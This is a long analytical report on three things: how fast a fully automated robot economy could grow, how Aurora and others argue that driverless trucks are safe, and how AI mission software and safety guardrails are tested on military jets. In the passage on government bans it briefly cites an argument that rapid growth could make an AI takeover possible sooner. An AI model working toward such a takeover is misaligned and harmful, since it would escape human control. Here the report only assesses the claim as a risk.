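Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reached a similar figure by a different method. He used the US government's tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could grow if it reinvested its output. He found that output would double about once a year, or in well under two years when he included construction time. Starting from today's economy, he expects the first doubling of total production to take several years, because hardly any of the necessary robots exist. His agreement with Davidson and Hadshar supports their arithmetic, but all three assume AI that can do any physical job once it has a suitable body.

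### A toy model

The numbers in this model are invented to illustrate the argument. Suppose that making one robot, including all its inputs, takes 5,000 robot-hours, and that every robot works 6,000 hours a year, only on making robots and their inputs.

growth rate = 6,000 ÷ 5,000 = 1.2 per year

doubling time = 0.693 ÷ 1.2 = 0.58 years, or about seven months

The 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2, which appears because each new robot starts work as soon as it is finished. A thousand robots would become about 400,000 in five years and 163 million in ten. Each row of the table changes only one assumption.

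| Change | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Half the robots' hours go to other work | 14 months |
| New mines, chip plants and power stations raise the cost to 15,000 robot-hours per robot | 21 months |
| Robots wear out after 12,000 working hours on average | 12 months |
| Robots wear out after 5,000 working hours on average | Never: each robot only replaces itself |
| Chip plants can equip only a million robots a year, and a million robots already exist | 1 year, then 2, then 4 |
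| People must do a twentieth of the work, and their number is fixed | 7 months until output has grown 20-fold, then longer each time |

Growth slows if each robot takes more robot-hours to build, but a fixed supply of any necessary part ends exponential growth. If chip capacity doubled every three years, the robot stock would eventually double only every three years too, however fast the robots worked. If building a robot takes 15,000 robot-hours and each robot lasts 12,000 hours, the stock shrinks, because robots wear out before they can build their replacements. Service life therefore matters as much to the argument as intelligence, and ZhaoFeng's robots have not yet run long enough for theirs to be known.

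Energy would become a limit later. A robot that draws 500 watts for 6,000 hours a year uses 3,000 kilowatt-hours. A hundred million such robots would need about 1% of the electricity the world now generates, and 10 billion would need all of it, not counting the power for the factories. If the number of robots doubled every seven months, it would grow from one million to 10 billion in less than eight years.

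### Objections and replies

Aghion, Jones and Jones argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that essential tasks that are hard to improve can hold back an economy even when everything else becomes cheap. Binder replies that automation frees workers from all the other tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, and he expects AI to have taken over the remaining tasks by then. In the toy model, 20-fold growth takes two and a half years. Binder's reply holds only if the freed workers can do the tasks that remain, and a former van driver, for example, can't quickly learn to repair the machines in a chip plant.

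Raw materials could also limit growth. Davidson and Hadshar argue that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people used materials more efficiently, found substitutes or mined more. They add that the human body is made of abundant elements, so a capable machine doesn't have to contain scarce ones. Binder points out that mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so even much higher mining costs would do little to slow growth. But he expects cheap oil to run out, and thinks replacing fossil fuels would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

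These replies are more convincing over decades than over months. Past economies took a generation to double, which left time to open mines and redesign products, and a mine often takes more than ten years to go from discovery to production. An input can also be essential to a factory even if it is a small share of the cost. Magnets are a minor expense in a robot, but a motor designed around them won't run without them. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge a related weakness in their estimate of later speeds, which is that some type of machine or infrastructure could get cheaper much more slowly than robots do and slow everything else.

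Some economists expect far less from AI. Daron Acemoglu estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that it would add only about 1% to American output over ten years. Binder objects that this kind of estimate assumes AI will keep its 2023 abilities, which have proved a poor guide to later ones. But both could be right, because Acemoglu was forecasting a single decade, while Binder is asking what would follow from an AI that doesn't yet exist.

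Binder's claim that hardware is not the bottleneck is harder to defend. He is right that people have long used remote-controlled machines to perform surgery and build underwater structures, which shows that a machine can be dexterous enough if its controller is good enough. But those machines are expensive, and technicians maintain them. An industrial explosion requires cheap hands that last for thousands of hours and can be repaired by other robots, and Tesla is still working on cost and durability.

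Governments could also forbid the build-out. Binder doubts that a ban would last, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer, and a two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. Davidson and Hadshar add that rapid growth could give the leading country a decisive military advantage and make an AI takeover possible sooner. A country that wanted to go ahead alone would still need motors, chips and machine tools, which most countries import. A supplier can slow a buyer down without any treaty on robots, as China can with its magnet licences.

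## Taking the driver out of a truck

A factory can put a barrier around a robot that hasn't been proven safe, but a driverless truck weighing up to 36 tonnes when loaded travels at 65 miles per hour among people who never agreed to be near it. Before removing the driver, a company has to decide how much evidence of safety is enough.

A company developing a driverless truck starts by limiting the conditions in which the truck will drive. It adds backups for the brakes, steering and sensors, and tests the truck in simulation and with a person at the wheel. It then writes an argument that the truck is safe enough, gets any permission the law requires, and sends the truck out without a driver, usually on a single route. Each new route or type of weather requires more of the same work. Aurora Innovation, an American company, began hauling freight without drivers between Dallas and Houston in spring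 2025 and has publicly described most of these steps.

### Where and when the truck may drive

An operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is meant to work unaided. According to Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), the company limited its first driverless trips to sustained winds of up to 25 miles per hour and gusts of up to 35, and put off driving in bad weather until later. It keeps the trucks off icy roads. The routes run between terminals outside dense urban areas, so the trucks spend most of their time on highways. The software does not drive the trucks outside the domain.

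Braking distance limits how fast a driverless truck can safely travel. A loaded truck that takes one second to react and then slows by 2 metres per second every second needs about 240 metres to stop from 65 miles per hour. Aurora says its long-range lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, can detect objects more than 450 metres away. If dust cut that range to 150 metres, the truck would have to slow to about 50 miles per hour to be sure of stopping in time. Dust storms are common in parts of Texas and Arizona, and Aurora had to test how its trucks behaved in them before it opened the route from Fort Worth to El Paso, according to its *3Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2025).

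### Backups and tests

Aurora's trucks have backup systems for steering, braking, power, computing and communication. Backups help most when the two copies fail for different reasons. Suppose a brake controller fails once in 10,000 hours and the truck needs six minutes to leave the highway (both figures are invented). If the two copies fail independently, the backup fails during those six minutes in one case out of 100,000, so the truck loses both about once in a billion hours. But if one failure in a hundred disables both copies, for example because of a flaw in shared software, the truck loses both once in a million hours, a thousand times as often.

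After a serious fault, the truck tries to stop safely, preferably at a chosen place on a side road and otherwise on the shoulder. But pulling over can cause harm. In October 2023, a robotaxi from General Motors' Cruise subsidiary hit a woman in San Francisco whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 6 metres while pulling towards the kerb. Aurora has programmed a separate response to collisions, which ends with the truck locking itself in place so that rescuers can approach.

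During road tests, a trained driver takes over whenever something looks wrong. Careful drivers often step in when there is no danger, so engineers replay the takeover in simulation to find out what the truck would have done. Some situations are too rare to wait for. Aurora had never encountered a person lying in a traffic lane on public roads, so it staged the scene on a test track.

Aurora also simulated fatal crashes that involved heavy trucks on its launch route between 2018 and 2022. In 29 of them, its system could have been driving the vehicle that started the crash, and it avoided all 29 in simulation. This is useful evidence that the system doesn't repeat fatal human mistakes, but much weaker evidence about mistakes only a machine would make, since crashes caused by human drivers contain no examples of those.

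### How a safety case is argued

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers start with one broad claim and divide it into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to check. A simplified chain, based on Aurora's account of how its trucks handle a burst tyre, might look like this:

1. The truck is acceptably safe without a driver between Dallas and Houston.
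2. When a part fails, the truck reaches a safe stop.
3. When a tyre bursts at 65 miles per hour, the truck detects the damage and leaves the traffic lanes.
4. The evidence is a set of track tests with burst tyres, plus an audit showing that the engineers followed the test plan.

Aurora distinguishes product evidence, such as the test results, from process evidence, such as the audit. A safety case needs both, because good test results are weak evidence if the engineers left out the runs that went badly.

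Aurora (2022) counted about 200 claims in its safety case for trucks with an operator aboard, almost 500 for trucks without one, and about 550 for trucks that customers own and run themselves. Removing the operator eliminates the claims about operator training but adds many more, because the truck now has to handle every failure on its own.

Each claim goes to a team that gathers the evidence, and a Safety Review Board of Aurora's senior leaders makes the final decision. If the truck fails to meet a requirement, the company can fix the problem, reduce the risk or accept it. A "closed" safety case therefore means that the company is satisfied that it has dealt with every claim, though some known risks may remain. Kodiak AI (2026), a rival trucking company, announced in September that its safety case was 93% ready, but such a figure is hard to interpret because the last 7% may include the hardest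 claims.

### Who checks the argument

In early 2026 Aurora hired Edge Case, a safety engineering company, to review its safety case. Over three months, Edge Case examined the structure of the whole argument and checked a sample of claims that it chose itself. It used American federal guidance and industry standards, including UL 4600, which covers safety cases for autonomous products. It concluded that the safety case was well structured, in line with good practice and actively maintained.

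Sampling usually finds widespread carelessness but can easily miss a single serious error. Edge Case's announcement gives no sample size, but if its reviewers checked 50 of 500 claims and 25 of the 500 were unsound, they would have about a 7% chance of missing all 25. If only one claim were unsound, they would have a 90% chance of missing it.

Aurora paid for the review, and its chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board. Edge Case says he has no part in choosing projects or influencing reports. The review also followed the first driverless trips by about a year, so it could not have informed the decision to launch.

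Other companies have bought similar checks. Waymo (2025), the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports that the German testing firm TÜV SÜD audited how Waymo creates and manages its safety case. Such an audit can show that a company follows a sound procedure, but a regulator would still want to know whether the evidence supports the conclusion. *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2026), an engineering paper, calls systematic methods for judging safety cases underdeveloped and proposes one that examines the reasoning and the quality of the evidence separately.

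### Aurora's record, and its rivals

Aurora's trucks had driven nearly 440,000 driverless miles by the end of June 2026, and the company had ten driverless routes by July, according to *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026). Most of those miles were probably driven with somebody in the cab, although nobody was steering, because soon after the 2025 launch the truck maker Paccar asked Aurora to put an observer in the driver's seat of Paccar's trucks. Aurora said there was no safety or technical problem, and that the observer only monitored the trip and helped with breakdowns.

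Aurora (2025) planned to remove the observer in the second quarter of 2026 by using trucks from another maker, International. Those trucks, which have second-generation hardware, entered service in July. Aurora says the new equipment should last a million miles and cost half as much. An employee still rides in the rear seat on some trips to help at the roadside.

Production has been slower than the company hoped. In July Aurora (2026) expected to finish the year with 200 driverless trucks in operation. Late parts and quality checks then delayed assembly, finanzen.at's *Aurora* (2026) reports. By early December the company had only a little over 20 trucks built or in the fleet and was aiming to add 20 a week, according to *Aurora Innovation Aktie* (2026). At that rate it would have about 100 by the end of the year.

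Kodiak AI plans to start driverless long-haul service by the end of 2026. It already runs driverless trucks on private roads in the Texas oilfields, where driving is much easier because there is little other traffic. Volvo uses Aurora's system in its own truck. Its 200-mile service between Dallas and Oklahoma City began under human supervision, according to *Aurora expands autonomous truck networks with Volvo, McLane*, and Volvo plans to start driverless trips in the first quarter of 2027.

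In November 2025 the Chinese company Pony.ai announced convoys in which a truck with a safety operator leads four driverless ones. It expects this arrangement to cut the cost per kilometre by 29%. The operator can deal with unusual situations for the whole convoy, but the trucks have to travel together, which suits busy freight routes better than scattered deliveries.

### What 440,000 miles can show

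Aurora reports no collisions attributed to its system. To see what such a record says about deaths, assume that fatal crashes happen independently at a constant rate per mile. The chance of having none is:

chance of no fatal crash = e^(−rate × miles)

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. That happens when rate × miles equals 3.0, the natural logarithm of 20.

upper bound = 3.0 ÷ 440,000 = 680 per 100 million miles

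*Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, uses a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for American drivers of all vehicles. Aurora's mileage alone can't rule out a death rate more than 600 times as high. Nobody thinks its trucks are that dangerous, but that judgment rests on other evidence.

Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles a vehicle would have to drive without a failure to show that it is at least as safe as a human driver. The table shows their results, along with the number of events human drivers would be expected to have in 440,000 miles.

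| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Expected in 440,000 miles | Failure-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 0.005 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 0.34 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 0.84 | 1.6 million |

An average human driver would have a 43% chance of covering 440,000 miles without a reported crash, so Aurora's record is good but unremarkable. The comparison also favors Aurora, because the company leaves out crashes that it attributes to others and because people crash less per mile on interstate highways than on other roads.

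A hundred trucks that each drove 200,000 miles a year would need nearly 14 years to reach 275 million miles. A single death would also end the test, whoever caused it. A system twice as safe as human drivers would have a 78% chance of at least one death over that distance, so the test would probably fail to show that it was safe.

Companies therefore rely on more frequent events. They can get an answer from less severe crashes within a few million miles, and sooner from near misses and hard braking. Aurora watches for a rise in hard braking as an early warning. But nobody yet knows how many of a machine's near misses correspond to one serious crash, and the ratio for human drivers may not apply. Simulation covers rare dangers, provided its pedestrians, brakes and sensors behave like real ones.

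Larger fleets would eventually settle the question. FreightWaves' *Aurora and Hirschbach expand partnership for 500 Aurora Driver-powered trucks* reports that the haulier Hirschbach plans to own 500 of the trucks, with deliveries starting in 2027. The plan could produce 500 million driverless miles, nearly twice RAND's figure, according to the report, but the agreement was not binding when the companies announced it.

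### Robotaxis and the larger body of evidence

Waymo has driven far more miles without a driver than any trucking company. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026. Assuming 8 miles per ride, including the empty driving between passengers, Waymo would cover 275 million miles in California alone in under two years at that rate.

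The most detailed peer-reviewed comparison is by Waymo researchers Kusano and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. They compared Waymo's crashes up to January 2025 with human crashes on similar roads in the same areas. They counted crashes regardless of fault and adjusted the human figures for crashes that people don't report. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. Later updates on the company's website, covering more than 100 million miles, gave similar results.

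Critics have pointed out that Waymo employees did the study, that the adjustment for unreported crashes is uncertain, and that the human drivers include drunk people and people in old cars. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo et al., 2024), a joint study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, used liability claims instead of police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had two bodily injury claims, while human drivers would have had about 26. The reduction was still about 90% when the researchers compared Waymo only with recent car models, so the inclusion of old cars matters less than it might seem.

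Empty cars also complicate the comparison. Hubbard reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles are now driven without a passenger, which leaves fewer people to be injured in a crash. But Kusano and colleagues also found about 80% fewer crashes that set off an airbag, a measure that depends much less on how many people are inside. The evidence is therefore strong that Waymo has fewer injury crashes than average drivers on the streets it serves. The evidence on deaths is much weaker, because human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one death in 56.7 million miles.

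A good average can hide a mistake that every car in the fleet makes. In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software of more than 1,200 cars after some had hit gates and chains. In the following months its cars illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin. The school district had counted 19 cases by late November, at least five of them after Waymo changed the software. Federal regulators opened an investigation, and Waymo issued another recall in December. One software update can correct thousands of cars, an advantage over retraining thousands of drivers, but the Austin cases show that the first update may not work.

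Tesla has much less evidence. Its robotaxis had driven nearly 2 million unsupervised miles by October 2026, according to a company update that ETV Bharat reproduces. Tesla describes this as eightfold growth in a quarter. If that refers to the total, its robotaxis had driven only about 250,000 such miles by the end of June, fewer than Aurora. Average human drivers would have about four reported crashes in 2 million miles, so a fair comparison of minor crashes is becoming possible, but the highlights Tesla published include no crash figures.

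None of these results transfers directly to trucks, because robotaxis do most of their driving on city streets, at speeds where they can stop within a few car lengths. The results do show that a driverless system can do better than human drivers, and trucking companies can use the same method to make that comparison once their trucks have driven enough miles.

### Help from a distance

In remote assistance, a person in a control centre advises a vehicle without driving it. Aurora's specialists can see the truck's sensor feeds and suggest, for example, how to get past an unusual road closure. The truck's software stays in control and follows a suggestion only if it determines that doing so is safe. Remote driving would be riskier, because a truck at 65 miles per hour travels about 15 metres during a half-second video delay.

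One specialist can help many vehicles. In February 2026 Waymo told a US senator that it had about 70 people on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. This works as long as the cars need help at different times. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars reached dead traffic lights and sent requests for confirmation before crossing. The requests formed a backlog, and stopped cars blocked streets.

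A rough calculation shows how quickly this can happen. If each of the 3,000 cars makes one request every four hours and each request takes two minutes, the requests would keep 25 people busy. If 1,000 cars then started asking every ten minutes, those cars alone would need 200 people. Before approving a larger fleet, a regulator should ask what the vehicles do when nobody answers. The question is more pressing for trucks, since long rural routes may have stretches with no mobile signal.

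### Permission to drive

Manufacturers in the United States certify that their vehicles meet existing safety standards, and federal regulators do not approve a driverless system before it goes on the road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration collects crash reports, investigates defects and can order recalls. The states decide whether driverless vehicles may operate. Texas has required an authorisation from its motor vehicle department since May 2026. California now permits driverless trucks too, but companies must first complete a period of testing with drivers, which Aurora has applied to begin.

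Old rules can also block driverless trucks because they assume that every truck has a driver. When a truck breaks down, federal law requires the driver to put warning triangles on the road. Aurora first got a three-month waiver to use flashing lights on the cab instead, as FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso* describes, and later got a five-year exemption.

In China, cities and provinces issue most permits, within a national pilot scheme that began in November 2023, so a company may have permission at one end of a freight route but not at the other. The city of Beijing's law on autonomous vehicles, in force since April 2025, requires companies to complete road tests and demonstrations before trial operations with customers.

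The European Union has had technical approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, but at first only for small production runs, and each member state still decides where the vehicles may drive. Germany allows them in approved areas if a remote supervisor can switch them off. In January 2026, a United Nations working party on vehicle rules approved a draft regulation that would require a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after launch. UN regulations of this type bind only the countries that apply them. Japan and most of Europe belong to the relevant agreement, while the United States and China do not.

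### What happens to drivers

Aurora estimates that a mile costs $1.99 with a driver and $1.84 without, a saving of less than 8%. The larger gain comes from longer working hours. American drivers may drive for at most 11 hours before they must rest, and the 600-mile trip from Fort Worth to El Paso takes almost that long at an average of 55 miles per hour. Trucking Dive reports that hauliers find the route hard to staff. A driverless truck can unload and leave again the same day.

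Hirschbach says autonomous trucks will take over the long, unpopular routes and let its drivers work closer to home. In *Driverless?* (2018), the sociologist Steve Viscelli expected a similar shift but was less optimistic about what the new jobs would pay. He estimated that automation put about 294,000 long-distance driving jobs at risk in the United States, many of them among the better-paid ones.

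How fast those jobs disappear depends largely on where and in what conditions the trucks can drive themselves. Mohan and Vaishnav (2022), in *Impact of Automation on Long Haul Trucking Operator-Hours in the United States*, found that automated trucks restricted to the southern states would affect about 10% of long-haul drivers' hours, while trucks that could drive across the country in all weather would affect up to 94%.

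Aurora wants 30,000 driverless trucks on the road by 2030. If each drove 200,000 miles a year, twice the 100,000 a long-haul driver covers, they would do the work of 60,000 people, about a fifth of the jobs Viscelli counted. At that rate, the 20 or so trucks Aurora had in early December could do the work of about 40 people.

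## Handing flight and air combat to software

A driverless truck can pull over when its software has a problem, but a jet has to keep flying. Engineers therefore separate the software that keeps a combat aircraft in the air from the software that makes combat decisions, so that a bad tactical decision doesn't also cause a loss of control.

### Flight control, tactics and orders

The lowest layer is flight control. The F-16's designers gave up natural stability to make the jet more agile, so a computer has to correct its attitude continuously. In *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, Air Force test pilot Search (2025) repeats a saying that the pilot doesn't fly an F-16 but sends requests to this computer. An AI agent can send the same requests, and Search cites research suggesting that it is unlikely to succeed if it instead moves the rudder and other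 control surfaces directly.

Mission autonomy is the software layer above flight control that chooses manoeuvres and tactics. It might select a turn towards an enemy aircraft, and flight control then calculates how to make the turn. A human commander, on the ground or in another aircraft, sends orders to the mission software over a data link and decides whether the software may use a weapon.

The US Air Force has standardised how mission software connects to aircraft, in what it calls the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, or A-GRA. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*, software companies receive a development kit, and the aircraft makers connect the finished mission software to flight control. The standard is meant to speed up updates, and the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's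 *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures* explains that engineers can update mission software without affecting airworthiness. It is also meant to encourage competition, because the Air Force doesn't want to depend on an aircraft's maker for every later change to the aircraft's tactics.

In February 2026 a prototype jet from the American company Anduril flew part of a flight with Hivemind, mission software from its rival Shield AI, and the rest with Anduril's own Lattice. The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice AIs* (2026) describes the many simulations and hardware tests that preceded the flight. The switch is good evidence that both programs can connect to the jet, but no evidence that they perform equally well in combat. An airworthy jet can still fly into its neighbour if its mission software commands the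 wrong turn. Keeping mission software separate from flight control software saves engineers from repeating the airworthiness tests after a mission software update, but they still have to test the tactics.

### Learning to dogfight in simulation

Engineers usually train air-combat agents by reinforcement learning in a very large number of simulated fights, rewarding them for reaching a firing position and penalizing them for being hit or crashing. Engineers can also divide a fight into simpler tasks, train a policy for each and add a selector that switches between them.

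The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky military research, began its Air Combat Evolution programme in 2019. In August 2020 it held the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between AI agents flying simulated F-16s. The winning agent, built by a small company, Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in the simulator. DARPA (2020) said it held the trials to earn a fighter pilot's respect and attract more developers.

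The conditions favoured the agent. It received its opponent's exact position, whereas the pilot had to find the other jet through a virtual-reality headset. The agent also relied on head-on gun attacks, which American training rules forbid because of the risk of collision. The contest showed that an agent can aim and manoeuvre better than a good pilot when it has exact position data.

Most modern air combat takes place beyond visual range, with radar and missiles. *BVR Gym* (2024) adapts JSBSim, the flight model used in the 2020 contest, so researchers can train agents for these fights. Precise flying is less important at that distance, but the agent has to decide when to fire and when to turn away, often without knowing whether the enemy has already fired.

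Such agents are much narrower than frontier models. A dogfighting agent may be small enough to train in days, and its abilities are limited to what it learned in simulated fights. Its victory over a human pilot is therefore weak evidence of progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Frontier models could help engineers write simulators and test plans. Mission software does not have to use machine learning, because programmers can write tactics as if-then rules.

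### Limits that the software may not exceed

In 2024 Colonel James Valpiani, who ran the Air Force's Test Pilot School, said there was no civil or military procedure for certifying machine learning in flight-critical systems. One workaround is to leave the AI agent uncertified and have simpler software overrule it when the aircraft nears a dangerous limit.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe such a system. Engineers first define the limits, such as a minimum altitude or a boundary on the map. They then choose a backup manoeuvre, in this case a level turn through 180 degrees. During the flight a computer repeatedly predicts what would happen if the jet began that turn now. As the smallest predicted margin to any limit shrinks, the computer gives the backup manoeuvre more weight:

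command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

At λ = 0 the pilot has full control, and at λ = 1 the backup does. Suppose the pilot commands a roll towards the boundary at 30 degrees per second and the backup commands a roll away from it at 10. At λ = 0.5 the jet still rolls towards the boundary at 10 degrees per second, and at λ = 0.9 it rolls away at 6 degrees per second.

The system has to act early because a fast jet needs room to turn:

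turning radius = speed² ÷ (*g* × tan of the bank angle)

Here *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. At 200 metres per second and a bank of 60 degrees, the radius is about 2.4 kilometres. A jet flying straight at the boundary would have to begin its turn about 12 seconds before reaching it, plus the time it takes to roll into the bank. A 75-degree bank reduces the radius to 1.1 kilometres, but the pilot feels nearly four times normal gravity.

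The team tested the system in September 2024 on the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force has modified for testing software. Over five flights, the pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and *g*-force. The system completed all 14 test points. In one, the pilot tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards the boundary, but the jet stayed parallel to it.

The measured *g*-force exceeded its limit by less than 1 *g*, although the model the engineers used to set that limit predicted no overshoot. A mathematical guarantee of safety therefore applies only as far as the model describes the aircraft correctly. A human flew all the tests, and a learned agent might produce sequences of commands that a human would never try. Singletary and colleagues were testing their own invention, but they published recordings of what the pilot requested, what the computer commanded and what the jet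 did, so other engineers can check their conclusions.

### The X-62A against a crewed fighter

Air Combat Evolution had moved to the X-62A two years earlier. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counted 12 AI flight tests in December 2022, including both dogfights and combat beyond visual range. All the opponents were simulated, and a safety pilot could take control. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) names four organisations that supplied dogfighting agents, and reports no major problems but some differences from the simulations. DARPA skipped a planned intermediate stage with smaller aircraft, which saved at least a year.

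In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. The pilots and engineers started with defensive manoeuvres, went on to attacks and finished with nose-to-nose passes, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, jets on a collision course would have hit each other 1.1 seconds later.

Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. The programme had made 21 test flights by then. Even if the safety pilots had not intervened on any of them, the true rate of necessary interventions could be as high as 13% of flights, at 95% confidence.

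The engineers also changed more than 100,000 lines of software over those flights, or nearly 5,000 per flight. TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* describes almost daily reprogramming. The fast pace helped the engineers learn, but the 21 flights tested a series of different programs, so they can't count as 21 trials of the one that fought in September.

Defense One (2024) reports that officials withheld the AI's ratio of wins to losses for national security reasons. According to Breaking Defense, they said that the agents "performed well in general". They also said that the agents broke none of the training rules, which set safety and ethical limits for practice fights. The flights are therefore good evidence that a learned agent can manoeuvre safely near another jet with a person ready to intervene, but there are no public figures for how well it fights.

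Brandon Tseng, co-founder of Shield AI, which bought Heron Systems in 2021, told TWZ that the company's AI pilot wins 99.9% of engagements. Showing with 95% confidence that the win rate is at least that high would take about 3,000 fights without a defeat, so the figure almost certainly comes from simulation. It also means little unless we know who the opponents were.

The X-62A also had help that an enemy would not give it in a war. Search explains that the other jet sent its position and movement to the X-62A, which did not have to find it with radar or cameras. The agent had fewer than 100 numbers to interpret, while a fighter's sensors can produce megabits of data every second. The test therefore left out much of the hardest work in air combat.

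### Flying without a pilot aboard

The Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme is the Air Force's attempt to put such software into service. It began with two uncrewed jets. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A first flew that October. The Y marks a prototype, so the production versions are the FQ-42A and FQ-44A. Aerotech News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft, YFQ-42A takes to the air for flight testing* (2025) describes three levels of testing. The makers test their own aircraft, evaluators at Edwards Air Force Base in California run independent tests, and an Experimental Operations Unit in Nevada works out how a squadron would use them.

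In February 2026 the YFQ-42A flew for more than four hours with Sidekick, mission software from Collins Aerospace. An operator on the ground sent commands and the aircraft carried them out, according to the summary in Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*. General Atomics called the flight semi-autonomous, which is fair because a person was still choosing what the aircraft should do. A four-hour flight is a useful test of whether the software and the aircraft exchange data reliably, but it doesn't test tactics.

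Announcements can also use a familiar term in an unfamiliar sense. In December 2025 Hivemind flew two of the US Navy's BQM-177A target drones together off California. NAVAIR (2026), the Navy's aviation command, called it a first for a mission "beyond the visual range of the remote-control operator". Here the phrase means only that the operator could not see the aircraft, whereas in air combat "beyond visual range" means fighting an enemy too far away to see.

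Test crews then have to learn how to operate the aircraft away from a test centre. In July 2026 the Experimental Operations Unit took YFQ-44As to Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where airmen refuelled them, loaded them with inert AIM-120 missiles and launched them again. The aircraft took part in simulated combat near crewed aircraft. According to Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026), the Air Force's operational test centre collected data. The centre's findings should be more useful to a buyer than the makers' announcements, if the Air Force publishes them.

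### Flying with fighters

General Atomics has used an older drone, the MQ-20 Avenger, as a stand-in for the new jets. In October 2025 an F-22 pilot controlled one from a tablet in the cockpit. In February 2026 another F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20 through patrols and simulated attacks, using government software that ran on the fighter itself. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots* reports the company's claim that the drone used its own sensors to make independent decisions.

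By September both CCA designs were flying with crewed fighters. Newdick (2026), in *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*, and Trevithick (2026), in *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*, describe true teaming trials as still to come. Flying alongside a fighter is a useful check on safe separation, but it doesn't require the fighter's pilot to command the drone.

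That step came in October, when an F-22 pilot gave a single YFQ-44A broad instructions and the drone's software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* lists six Air Force organisations that took part. The Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres, the tasks or any details of the software, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*. Shield AI later said the software was Hivemind. These disclosures don't show whether the tactics were learned or written as rules.

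On 26 October several CCAs flew in formation for the first time and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. Stassis (2026) reported the flight on 10 November in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*. The account comes from Shield AI. UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time* notes that the company did not say how many aircraft took part or which models they were. Coordinated tactics are an advance on one drone following one pilot. The announcement describes what the aircraft attempted, but it gives no results for the simulated fights, so it is not evidence of how well they performed.

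### Cost, schedule and accidents

General Atomics and Anduril both won production contracts in June 2026. The Air Force wants 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032, within a total fleet of 1,000. For fiscal 2027 it has requested $996.5 million to buy aircraft, $1.37 billion for research and development, and $150 million for advance purchases for the following year.

Frank Kendall, Air Force secretary until January 2025, wanted each aircraft to cost a quarter to a third as much as an F-35, or roughly $25 million to $30 million. At that price the 2027 purchase money would buy 33 to 40 aircraft, if the Air Force spent all of it on airframes. Reaching 500 by the end of 2032 would take an average of about 83 a year over six years, so the schedule will slip unless orders more than double soon.

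The Air Force also planned to choose the mission software separately from the aircraft, with five companies competing to supply it. Manufacturers are preparing for a second round of aircraft purchases, known as Increment 2. *Northrop Grumman's Talon Blue Collaborative Combat Aircraft Has Flown* (Rogoway, 2026) reports the first flight of one contender. Northrop has also flown Hivemind on a different test jet, the Talon IQ, and switched back to its own software during the flight. A newcomer can therefore start with mission software that has already flown on other aircraft. But tactics suited to one jet's turning ability and sensors may fail on another, so a software company can transfer its code more easily than its test results.

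Known setbacks in the wider effort include engine damage to an Anduril YFQ-44A, which the company calls Fury, during a ground test in summer 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported the damage that November. The Kratos XQ-58A Valkyrie, an earlier experimental wingman, was damaged on landing in 2019. Neither incident is strong evidence about mission software. A crash investigation should establish which layer failed, because a broken engine and a bad tactical decision need different remedies.

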